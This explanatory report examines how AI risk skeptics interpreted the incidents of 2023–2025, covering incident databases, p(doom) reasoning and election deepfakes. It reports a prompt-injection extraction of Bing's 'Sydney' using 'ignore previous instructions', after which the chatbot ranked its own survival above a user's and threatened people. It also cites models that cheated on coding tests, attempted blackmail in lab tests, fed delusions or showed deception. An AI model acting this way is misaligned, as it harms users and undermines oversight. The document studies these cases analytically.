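# How AI risk skeptics interpreted the AI incidents of 2023–2025

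## Who are the skeptics, and what happened between 2023 and 2025?

AI risk skeptics are researchers and commentators who doubt some part of the argument that artificial intelligence could soon cause a catastrophe. The argument is decades old, but most of the public first heard it after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the likely next word). In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Between 2023 and 2025, AI systems were involved in many public harms, including fraud, fake pornography, suicides and a spying campaign, but no catastrophe occurred. Skeptics drew different conclusions from that record, largely because they had doubted different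 parts of the argument.

In this report, an incident is a reported event in which an AI system caused, or contributed to, harm or a near miss. Most incidents involve ordinary harm, which is familiar in kind and limited in scale, such as someone losing money or a lawyer misleading a judge. Catastrophe means mass death or a lasting loss of human control, with extinction as the extreme case. Misuse is harm that a person causes by using an AI system with bad intent. Misalignment is an AI system acting against the intent of its developer or user, which can happen even when no one intends harm. P(doom), which began as a half-joking label, is a person's stated probability that AI leads to extinction or a comparable outcome. Two people's figures are rarely comparable, because one may count only extinction, another may also count a future in which everyone survives but humans are no longer in control,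 and many give no date.

### Four people and their doubts

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, for his work on neural networks. His main argument is that bigger language models will not reach human-level intelligence, because text carries too little information about how the physical world behaves for a system to learn planning from it. He also argued that they would stay unreliable because errors accumulate. If each word a model produces has a small chance e of introducing an error that can't be corrected, the chance that an answer of n words is still correct is (1 − e)^n. With e at 1 percent, a 500-word answer has less than a 1 percent chance of being correct. The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent and permanent, so the formula doesn't hold for a model that corrects its mistakes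 later in an answer. LeCun does expect machines with a different design to match people some day, and he expects engineers to build in the safeguards as they develop them. In June 2023 he told the BBC that the idea of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous".

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, shares LeCun's low opinion of language models but agrees with him on little else. He holds that they reproduce patterns in text without reliably distinguishing true from false, and will therefore keep making things up. In a June 2023 AFP interview, published by The Star as *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, he called the existential threats overblown for the time being. By then he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May 2023 he had also testified beside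 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, before a US Senate subcommittee, where he asked for a safety review before any wide release, modeled on drug approval. These positions are consistent, because the unreliability of a product used by a hundred million people is a reason to regulate it.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, came to the subject through products that did not work. He and his colleagues collected about 50 uses of machine learning that claim to predict whether individuals will do things such as reoffend or mistreat a child. He found that most of them used decades-old statistical methods rather than modern AI. He concluded that vendors oversell and that institutions with a lot at stake adopt new methods slowly.

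Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student at Princeton and Narayanan's co-author in these years, studied how machine-learning results fail outside the laboratory. One of their favourite examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic for spotting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was in effect using the doctor's diagnosis to make its prediction.

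Narayanan and Kapoor set out their general view in the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI's effects will be minor. They separate the invention of AI methods from the building of products and from adoption by people and organisations. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and they expect the large economic effects to take decades. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but reject the common argument that more capable systems must end up with enough power to escape human control. They think firms, regulators and engineers can keep that power limited. They still accept that disaster is possible, and grant, for instance, that a misbehaving AI agent in control of almost every consumer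 device could wipe out data on a catastrophic scale. The essay leaves out military AI and describes what they take to be the median outcome, without giving a probability for that outcome or for an AI catastrophe.

The skeptics doubt at least four separate things: that language models lead to human-level AI, that they are reliable, that catastrophe is near, and that it is likely at all. LeCun doubts all four. In 2023, Marcus was firm in his doubts about the models but less sure of his doubts about catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about reliability, but their argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. In their newsletter, which they renamed AI as Normal Technology after their essay, they warned readers not to take them for AI skeptics and joked that only the Silicon Valley bubble could find their view skeptical. They were also puzzled that interest in the essay surged after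 OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025. They forecast that AI's effects will be slow even if capabilities advance quickly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their forecast.

A weakness of that position is that news about models can hardly ever count against it. News about deployment could, because that is where Narayanan and Kapoor place both the benefits and the risks. Incidents are news about deployment, so they ought to matter more to these two than to anyone else in the dispute.

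The same incident can also count differently for different skeptics. A chatbot that invents a court case is decent evidence for Marcus and LeCun's view that these systems are unreliable, but almost no evidence about whether catastrophe is likely. A skilful cyberattack by an AI system would undermine the view of anyone who was unworried because they thought AI was too weak to do damage. Narayanan and Kapoor could treat it, at least the first time, as an argument for better security.

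### The incidents

The table lists fourteen cases by type and then by date. Several come from *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a periodic list by an editor of the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI harms. Three come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI. The last one comes from *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), a TIME article. Much of this record consists of allegations, so the right-hand column is worth checking.

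| Type | Date | Incident | Account rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output against the developer's intent | February 2023 | Microsoft's Bing chatbot, "Sydney", produces threats and declarations of love | Users' transcripts |
| | July 2025 | xAI's chatbot Grok produces praise of Hitler after an update relaxes its filters | Stanford HAI |
| Errors that people relied on | March 2023 | New York lawyers file court precedents that ChatGPT invented | Court order |
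| | August 2024 | Florida police arrest the wrong man, allegedly after a false facial-recognition match | Atherton |
| | October 2025 | The consultancy KPMG publishes a report that allegedly contains made-up citations | Atherton |
| Physical accident | October 2023 | A Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco drags a pedestrian whom another car had struck | State regulators |
| Harm in conversation | February 2024 | A 14-year-old in Florida dies by suicide after months of talk with a Character.AI chatbot | His mother's lawsuit |
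| | March 2025 | ChatGPT's GPT-4o model allegedly reinforces a Californian's delusions before a suicide attempt | Atherton |
| Misuse | January 2024 | Fraudsters use a deepfake video call to take about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup | Hong Kong police |
| | January 2024 | Robocalls in a cloned Joe Biden voice urge New Hampshire Democrats not to vote | Federal regulators |
| | March 2025 | The actor Jin Dong speaks out about romance scams that use deepfakes of him | Stanford HAI |
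| | May 2025 | A school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, injures three pupils; the attacker reportedly planned it with ChatGPT | Atherton |
| | August 2025 | Scammers run cloned websites of the bankrupt retailer Joann, a fraud that AI tools make easier | Stanford HAI |
| | November 2025 | Anthropic discloses an espionage campaign that used its coding assistant, Claude Code | Booth |

The Sydney incident came first and was for a while the most famous, though nobody was hurt. On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of a new Bing search engine with a chatbot that ran on an early version of OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-4. "Sydney" was Microsoft's internal code name for the chatbot, and within days a Stanford student got it to print that name by telling it to ignore its previous instructions. The chatbot mostly worked well in short exchanges but drifted in long ones. When a German student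 who had posted the hidden instructions online asked about himself, the chatbot replied that it ranked its survival above his. In a conversation of about two hours, it declared its love for Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, and advised him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and on 17 February it capped each chat at five turns.

Narayanan and Kapoor give Sydney one sentence in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They treat it as a gap in testing: the developers had evidently not expected conversations of more than a handful of turns. They add that the application was, fortunately, not a very consequential one. On the stakes they are right, since Sydney could do little beyond searching the web and printing text. But a gap in testing only explains how the behaviour reached the public. It doesn't explain why a model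 that two of the best-equipped companies in the world had tuned to be helpful produced threats in the first place, and for people who worry about misalignment that is the whole question. (The five-turn cap didn't answer it either. It just kept users out of the region where the trouble was.)

The fabricated citations came from a personal injury lawsuit in New York. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. When Avianca asked the judge to dismiss the case because it was filed too late, Mata's lawyers responded in March 2023 with a brief that cited several precedents Avianca's lawyers could not find. Steven Schwartz, who had done the research for Mata's side, had used ChatGPT to look for cases, and six of the decisions did not exist. He had also asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real and received a reply that it was. When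 the judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered copies of the opinions, the lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had generated. In June 2023 Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the real judges named on the fake opinions.

The system failed just as Marcus describes, producing fluent text with no connection to the facts and no warning sign for the user. Narayanan and Kapoor might instead emphasize that the opposing side caught the error, a judge applied rules that long predate AI, and the damage stopped there. Neither reading easily predicts how long the trouble went on. Everyone in the profession heard about the Mata case, yet Atherton's list for May to July 2026 has 19 entries for failures in legal filings, policy papers, journalism and other formal records. They include a court's reported sanctioning of four lawyers in November 2025 and an April 2026 bankruptcy motion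 from Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known firms on Wall Street. Institutions did respond, but they learned slowly, perhaps because "slow diffusion" applies to caution as well as to technology.

The AI used in the Arup fraud worked as the fraudsters intended. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in London. He suspected a scam until he joined a video call and saw and heard what seemed to be the financial officer and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake, which Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had made from public video and audio. The employee sent HK$200 million (about US$25 million) to five bank accounts in 15 transfers, and learned of the fraud when he checked with head office. The police described the case in February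 without naming the firm, and Arup identified itself in May.

This is a clear case of misuse, and the fraud is an old one. Criminals were impersonating bosses by email long before they could do it on video. AI changed only a narrow part of the fraud, but an important one, because the employee sensibly looked for a second source and that was fake too. A phone call to a known number could easily have prevented the loss. The case is therefore hardly evidence that anyone had lost control of AI, though it does show that a habit of checking can stop working before people realize it.

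### Why nobody knows how common these harms are

Two counts of AI incidents are relevant to part of the dispute. The first, the AI Incident Database, collects harms and near harms from AI systems in real use. Its editors and outside contributors work mostly from news coverage, and they merge multiple reports of one event into a single entry. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* gives 233 incidents for 2024, up 56.4 percent from the previous year, which implies about 149 for 2023. The 2026 edition gives 362 for 2025. Before 2022, the yearly figure never reached 100.

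These totals move after the fact, because editors keep adding older events. In July 2025, according to The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025), the database already showed 265 incidents for 2024. The 2026 edition still uses 233. Measured from 233, the rise to 362 is 55 percent; measured from 265, it is 37 percent. (Neither is quite fair, since the figure for 2025 will grow as well.)

The second count comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. Stanford HAI reports that it peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months. That average would make roughly 3,900 a year, more than ten times the other database's figure for 2025. By 10 November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 entries in total, but these include hazards, which are events that could plausibly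 lead to harm but have not.

A tenfold gap between two counts of AI incidents suggests that they measure different things. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process in which software gathers news events linked to AI, and language models then sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Recent entries in the monitor cover a wide range of events, including job cuts at the airline Qantas, the deletion of a law professor's lecture notes by Anthropic's Claude (he got them back), and, as a hazard, a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs over 15 years. The OECD warns that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to be recorded as a new event, so a story that runs for weeks may be counted more than once.

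A deeper problem is that both databases depend on journalists. An incident enters the record if someone notices it, a reporter finds it interesting, and an editor or a program picks up the report. Daniel Atherton told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media attention to AI, and that the reports capture only a fraction of the harm people experience. The reports therefore overstate the growth in harm and understate its total, and nobody knows by how much. Stanford HAI points out that the AI Incident Database is skewed toward English-language media and prominent cases. An editor's curiosity also affects what gets recorded. In mid-2026, Atherton noticed reports of fake videos around an election in Kosovo and worked backward through the local press, which led to a cluster of entries for Kosovo. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

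Narayanan and Kapoor encountered the problem as users of a database. For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they reviewed cases from a database kept by the magazine WIRED and found that a video labeled as AI actually showed a hired actor. Once people expect AI fakes, they start to count ordinary fakes as AI.

Even a perfect list of incidents would not show how dangerous AI is without a measure of how much people use it, and estimates of use are loose. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a study in which 40 percent of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but the technology accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours, a sevenfold range. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share measures news coverage rather than how often incidents occur relative to use.

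The mix of incidents may be more informative than the total, though the same filters affect it. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts the AI Incident Database's entries by cause, attributes a smaller share of incidents to lack of capability or robustness in each year since 2021, and a growing share to people acting on purpose. Image, voice and video generators account for about half of all reports. Booth, using the same tool, reports an eightfold rise since 2022 in cases of malicious use, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. The tool relies on a language model to read the news stories, and its makers have not fully validated it. Because the total is growing fast, failures of the systems themselves could also be increasing in number even as their share falls. Voice-cloning fraud, for example, does the most damage when the software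 works, so the shift, if real, fits a little awkwardly with Marcus's emphasis on unreliability.

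## Can a record of ordinary harms show that fears of catastrophe were wrong?

Even a complete list of AI incidents would not settle whether fears of catastrophe are justified. People who hold those fears mostly expect a catastrophe from systems more capable than any that existed in 2025, so three years of fraud, invented citations and abusive chatbots do not contradict their view. The same incidents also fit the view that AI is manageable, since they can be seen as the usual troubles of a new technology. This gives little support to either view, because nearly any record of the present is consistent with nearly any view of the distant future.

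It helps to compare the views with each other. An incident supports a view only so far as that view made the incident more likely than its rival did. Statisticians call this comparison a likelihood ratio: the probability of the incident if one view is right, divided by its probability if the other is right. A ratio of 1 means that the incident is useless for choosing between those two views, however shocking it was. To apply the ratio, write a starting belief as odds and multiply:

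odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

A 10 percent chance that a view is right is the same as odds of 1 to 9. An event that is three times as likely if the view is right as if it is wrong raises those odds to 3 to 9, or 25 percent. The same rule applies when something does not happen.

### Three illustrations

The figures here are illustrations, and nobody has measured them.

An onlooker might give a 10 percent probability to the theory that advanced AI will eventually escape human control, with disastrous results. Most people who hold the theory put the danger in the future, so even if they are right, the chance of three years without a catastrophe was perhaps 95 percent. If they are wrong, the chance was 99 percent, since some other kind of AI disaster was still possible. The ratio of these chances is about 0.96, which lowers the onlooker's belief from 10 percent to about 9.6.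 The quiet years would be stronger evidence against a theory that put the danger earlier. If it had implied a 50 percent chance of catastrophe within those three years, the onlooker's belief would fall from 10 percent to about 5.

Predictions about elections are different because they can be checked by a known date. Suppose someone predicts a wave of AI misinformation big enough to disrupt a particular year's elections, and the onlooker thinks this is as likely as not. Suppose also that a quiet election year is 10 percent likely if the prediction was right and 90 percent likely if it was wrong. If the year turns out quiet, the onlooker's belief in the prediction should drop from 50 percent to 10 percent. This calculation doesn't show whether the 2024 elections were in fact quiet. Even if the prediction failed, that would be almost no evidence against the theory about loss of control, which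 implied nothing about elections.

Suppose an AI system acts against its instructions, and that such an incident was 80 percent likely by now if the loss-of-control theory is right and 40 percent likely if it is wrong, since faulty software also does things nobody asked for. An onlooker who gave the theory a 10 percent chance should raise that to about 18 percent. The onlooker should still think the theory is probably false, but the incident moved the estimate about twenty times as far as three quiet years did.

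Multiplying again for every similar incident would be a mistake. Five incidents would bring the onlooker's estimate to 78 percent only if they were independent. Models trained in similar ways on similar text tend to fail in similar ways, so a fifth incident adds little evidence beyond the first four.

### Where would real numbers come from?

Narayanan and Kapoor think most published probabilities of AI catastrophe are no better founded than the ones above. In a 2024 newsletter essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade someone who doubts a probability. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do. But human extinction by AI has no reference class, meaning a set of past events similar enough to count. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents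 that killed many people, but none of these is evidence about whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

A forecaster can also calculate a risk from a model of how the world works. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to the rare large ones, and can estimate how big an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. AI risk depends on technology and politics, for which nobody has a comparable model. That leaves forecasters with personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

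The incidents of 2023–2025 don't settle whether fears of catastrophe were wrong. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal notes that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that estimate would describe current AI, and people are worried about future AI.

Personal judgements of the risk of extinction also vary widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a months-long forecasting tournament from 2022 in which participants tried to persuade one another. Among the AI experts, the middle half of the estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25 percent to 12 percent. The superforecasters, who have strong records in predicting events such as elections and wars, had a median estimate of 0.38 percent.

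Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the superforecasters' records are not a reason to trust them, and support this with a thought experiment. Two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster reports them exactly. The other never goes below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. Their scores differ only on the few events below that floor, and only slightly there. If the floor is e, the average gap under the common logarithmic scoring rule is roughly e², while the random scatter in an average of N scores shrinks only as 1/√N. The gap therefore becomes visible when N is around 1/e⁴, or about a hundred million forecasts for a 1 percent floor.

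Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters could be exaggerating AI risk without anyone noticing, because it would take a hundred million forecasts to expose someone who exaggerates rare risks. The same reasoning undermines the skeptics' favourite inference, that three years without a catastrophe show the fears were exaggerated. A skeptic who draws that inference is relying on the kind of track record that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

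They conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development based on such numbers. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the restriction. They add that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander, a reader of the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, asked in a comment on the essay how they could be confident of that when they think the forecasts are so unreliable. His question is a fair one, and the claim that restrictions would backfire needs its own evidence. The question doesn't affect their argument about legitimacy, which concerns what a government can justify.

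Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also thinks a single probability misleads, though he would keep using numbers and give more than one. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. You know that at least one of the six sides has a star and that as many as four could. Someone who asks for a single probability might be told one in three, the share among the sides you have seen, and would not learn that half the die is unknown.

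A p(doom) of 25 percent can also hide how much evidence it is based on. One person might give that figure because they think the evidence is complete and points a quarter of the way toward catastrophe. Another might give it after assigning 0.1 percent to evidence for catastrophe, 0.3 percent to evidence against it, and the remaining 99.6 percent to ignorance. A well-documented incident should hardly change the first person's estimate, but it could easily change the second person's by a lot.

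These objections apply most strongly to the starting belief, since nobody can show that 10 percent is a better starting point than 1 percent. They apply less to the likelihood ratio, because people can say what each view led them to expect and argue about one incident at a time. In the election example, almost any sensible numbers lower the belief. The example of the disobedient AI is less conclusive, because someone who thinks ordinary bad software would have produced the same behavior just as often should not change their belief at all.

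### Asteroids and nuclear war

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor restated the complaint about numbers as a distinction between two kinds of risk. Early that year, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032. The asteroid's course already determined whether it would hit, so the 2 percent reflected gaps in the measurements, which further measurements closed. When an analyst gives nuclear war a 10 percent chance over the next decade, the uncertainty comes mostly from events nobody can foresee, and more observation probably won't remove it.

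Narayanan and Kapoor call that second sort of uncertainty stochastic. They call a risk speculative when, as with YR4, the true risk may be zero and research could find out. They regard catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative risk they discuss. In the standard story, an AI with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. Stories like this depend on assumptions about how AI systems pursue goals and how organisations would come to trust one with so much power, and Narayanan and Kapoor think research can test those assumptions.

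The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and soon far exceed human abilities. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group replies that the distinction is incoherent. Someone with perfect foreknowledge would also put the chance of nuclear war at either 0 or 100 percent, and whether one happens might depend on a fact unknown today, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan. Forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16 to 40 percent.

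That is a 2.5-fold spread, compared with a 48-fold spread among the middle half of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament. Even if estimates of very small probabilities naturally vary more, the two cases look very different. The AI Futures Project concedes that AI is the harder case but calls the difference one of degree. That seems right philosophically, but a large enough difference of degree can still matter to a government deciding what to do.

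The group's stronger objection is that even a genuine distinction would not justify giving speculative risks low priority. It points to a column by the economist Tyler Cowen from 3 March 2020, when people who extrapolated the growth of COVID-19 cases expected a global pandemic. Others, whom Cowen called base-raters, replied that very bad outcomes are rare and that the forecast depended on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as well in other countries as it had in China. Waiting for proof would have taken too long. The AI Futures Project anticipates the complaint that it picked a scare that came true over one that didn't, such as the 1910 panic about Halley's Comet. It answers that it only wants people to act on their best guess, and that being very uncertain doesn't justify acting as if they were sure they were safe.

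Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite recommend that, as the group partly acknowledges by saying it is interpreting them. They want governments to pay for research on AI risks, build early warning systems and protect whistleblowers. They oppose restricting who may build powerful AI before anyone knows whether the danger is real. Their asteroid example is less reassuring here than it seems, because astronomers could study YR4 without bringing it any closer, whereas researchers learn much of what they know about advanced AI from companies building it.

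### Can either side lose?

Some people hope for a warning shot, a limited AI disaster or near miss that reveals a larger danger in time to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) advise against counting on one in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that "superintelligences don't give warning shots," because an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt while people could still switch it off. They argue that any clear disaster would almost have to come from a weaker system, and that people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, AI companies might say that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics.

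On this view, the calm of 2023–2025 proves very little, as the illustration with the quiet years also shows. But if a theory predicts calm until the very end, calm isn't evidence for it either, so its supporters need other evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares cite misbehavior: models that cheated on coding problems, models that attempted blackmail in laboratory tests, chatbots that fed users' delusions, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler".

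In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) dispute Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that such incidents look just like what one would expect if AI systems had alien drives, and unlike what one would expect if it were easy to make AI nice. They answer that blackmail, flattery and antisemitism are thoroughly human. A model that learned from human writing might well pick them up. The three run an AI company, Mechanize, and open the paper by saying that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer.

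Much of this disagreement comes from comparing Yudkowsky and Soares's theory with different rivals. The incidents are good evidence for their theory over the idea that it's easy to make AI nice, but much weaker evidence for it over the idea that AI systems pick up human vices. They therefore offer little support for the theory's specific claim that AI systems are alien. That shouldn't completely reassure anyone, since a very powerful system with human vices could also do terrible damage.

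Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to foresee language models, or how easy it would be to make them friendly, and then insisting that their theory had been compatible with both all along. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, likewise remarks that AI has changed a great deal since 2022 while Yudkowsky's pessimism has not. A steady opinion does not prove a closed mind, but evidence for the rival view should still lower a person's confidence somewhat. Someone who starts out 95 percent confident and meets evidence that is twice as likely on the rival view should drop to about 90 percent.

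Under probability theory, if seeing an AI act against instructions makes someone more confident in a theory, seeing no such behavior must make them less confident. In the earlier illustration, misbehavior raised the onlooker's belief from 10 percent to 18. An absence of misbehavior, which was 20 percent likely if the theory was true and 60 percent likely otherwise, would have lowered it to about 3.6 percent. The average of the two resulting beliefs, weighted by how likely the onlooker thought each outcome was, is the original 10 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently say that the lack of a catastrophe means little and that the misbehavior means something, but they can't claim that misbehavior confirms the theory while good behavior would have meant nothing.

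Plenty of evidence could count against fears of catastrophe before any superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity gets only one try, because nobody can test a safeguard against a superintelligence until one exists. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a wide middle ground, and offer Microsoft as an example, since nobody can easily shut it down but it can't take over the world either. If AI agents spent years in that middle ground with real opportunities to resist control and hardly ever took them, that would count heavily against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. It would also count heavily against the theory if an AI company could trace a model's bad behavior to its cause, the way NASA traced the Apollo 1 fire to a probable fault in the wiring. Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody can do this for AI.

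Other people who fear catastrophe have made claims that are easier to test. *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of the book, stresses that AI safety advocates hold differing stories of how an AI takeover would happen, so evidence against one may not count against another. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article with Narayanan and Kapoor that Asterisk published in November 2025, the *AI 2027* team says it expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade. If the world still looked ordinary in 2035, that would be strong evidence against the team's view.

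Skeptics can also interpret almost any incident as consistent with their view. Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of normal includes mass surveillance, democratic backsliding and heavy job losses in particular occupations, all of which they think AI may worsen. A category this broad includes a $25 million deepfake fraud and would probably include a $25 billion one. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, and treat it as an engineering problem, though an important one.

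They have made some predictions that could prove wrong. The AI Futures Project quotes them as predicting that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Neither prediction is about incidents, but their confidence also depends on a belief that incidents could test. They believe that a system that misreads its orders or ignores the law will fail in low-stakes work, and that its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before they trust it with anything important. The strongest evidence against this belief would be an AI that passed its early trials, got access to something important, and then used that access against its owners' intent while they were unable or unwilling to stop it.

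That confidence also assumes that organisations adopt AI cautiously. The AI Futures Project replies that the least cautious ones will determine how quickly AI is adopted, and cites Grok as an example. xAI released an untested update, briefly took the chatbot down and then restored it, and people immediately resumed asking it for facts. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that their claim concerns highly consequential work. That answer is less convincing for medicine, where the AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Much of this use bypassed the hospital committees and formal trials that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow adoption.

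Researchers have asked both sides in advance what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks in 2023 studying one another's arguments. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent.

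The participants then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift their views. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations, so a yes would make them more worried, while a no would reassure the other group. Still, the researchers expected one of their top questions to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups. That figure is an average over the possible answers, so a surprising answer could close more of it. Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

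## Did the 2024 elections prove Narayanan and Kapoor right?

In March 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that freely available language models would bring a wave of disinformation. People could soon check this forecast, because there were many elections in 2024.

Narayanan and Kapoor made their forecast after someone leaked LLaMA, a language model that Meta had announced about a week earlier and meant to share only with researchers who applied. Many experts expected an explosion of scams and disinformation. In *The LLaMA Is Out of the Bag*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that slightly weaker models had been public for years, yet they knew of no documented malicious use apart from one research study. They did know of students who cheated with such models and of people who filled search results with spam. They agreed with the philosopher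 Seth Lazar that the cost of producing lies isn't what limits influence operations. They also wrote that they could be wrong, and that Marcus would no doubt have important counterarguments.

Marcus had already forecast the opposite. In Scientific American's *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous*, he wrote that Russian troll farms spent more than $1 million a month during the 2016 US election, while a custom-trained language model now cost less than $500,000 and would soon be cheaper. He concluded that automated misinformation at scale was "here to stay".

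Narayanan and Kapoor gave their fuller argument in June 2023, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*. They argued that AI makes false pictures easier to produce but doesn't get them into people's feeds, which is the harder part. Their example was an AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market. It was a poor fake, with fence bars that blurred into each other, and an old photograph of a bombing could have had the same effect. It spread because the account that posted it had a blue check mark on Twitter and so looked like a news organization, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers passed it on. Narayanan and Kapoor were sure that the 2024 campaigns would bring many more deepfakes, but they doubted that AI would make disinformation radically more effective.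 Effectiveness is harder to check than the number of deepfakes.

The best-known warning on the other side came in January 2024. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2024* (2024), more than 1,400 experts, policy-makers and business leaders ranked misinformation and disinformation as the world's biggest risk over the next two years. The World Economic Forum (2024) attributed the growing concern largely to AI, which bad actors could use to flood the world with false narratives. A ranking of worries can't be proved wrong as clearly as a forecast, and this one covered misinformation of every kind. But anyone who took it to mean that AI would disrupt the 2024 elections could be proved wrong.

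### Seventy-eight cases

In December 2024, for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed all 78 entries in WIRED's database of known uses of AI in that year's elections around the world. They classed a case as deceptive if someone used AI to make people believe something false, for example with a fake clip of a candidate speaking. They didn't count parodies, chatbots' unintentional errors or a campaign's open use of AI. By this definition, 39 of the cases were not deceptive. In one, journalists in Venezuela used AI avatars to present the news so that the government couldn't retaliate against them. In another, a Californian candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his own voice to read his typed messages to voters.

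Narayanan and Kapoor first wrote that most of the uses were not deceptive, then corrected this because the figure was exactly half, 39 of 78. Excluding four financial scams that used politicians' faces, 39 of 74 uses, or 53 percent, were not deceptive. The correction hardly matters because the split is the study's least informative result. Harmless uses, however many, don't make an effective fake less dangerous. The more useful number is the 35 remaining deceptive political cases, which is very few for a year of elections worldwide.

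Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that in each deceptive case, the forger could have hired a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor to make a similar fake without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars. Many forgers didn't use AI at all. The News Literacy Project, which documented misinformation about the US election, found seven times as many "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or footage of unrelated events, as AI-generated ones. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, making him appear to predict his opponent's victory.

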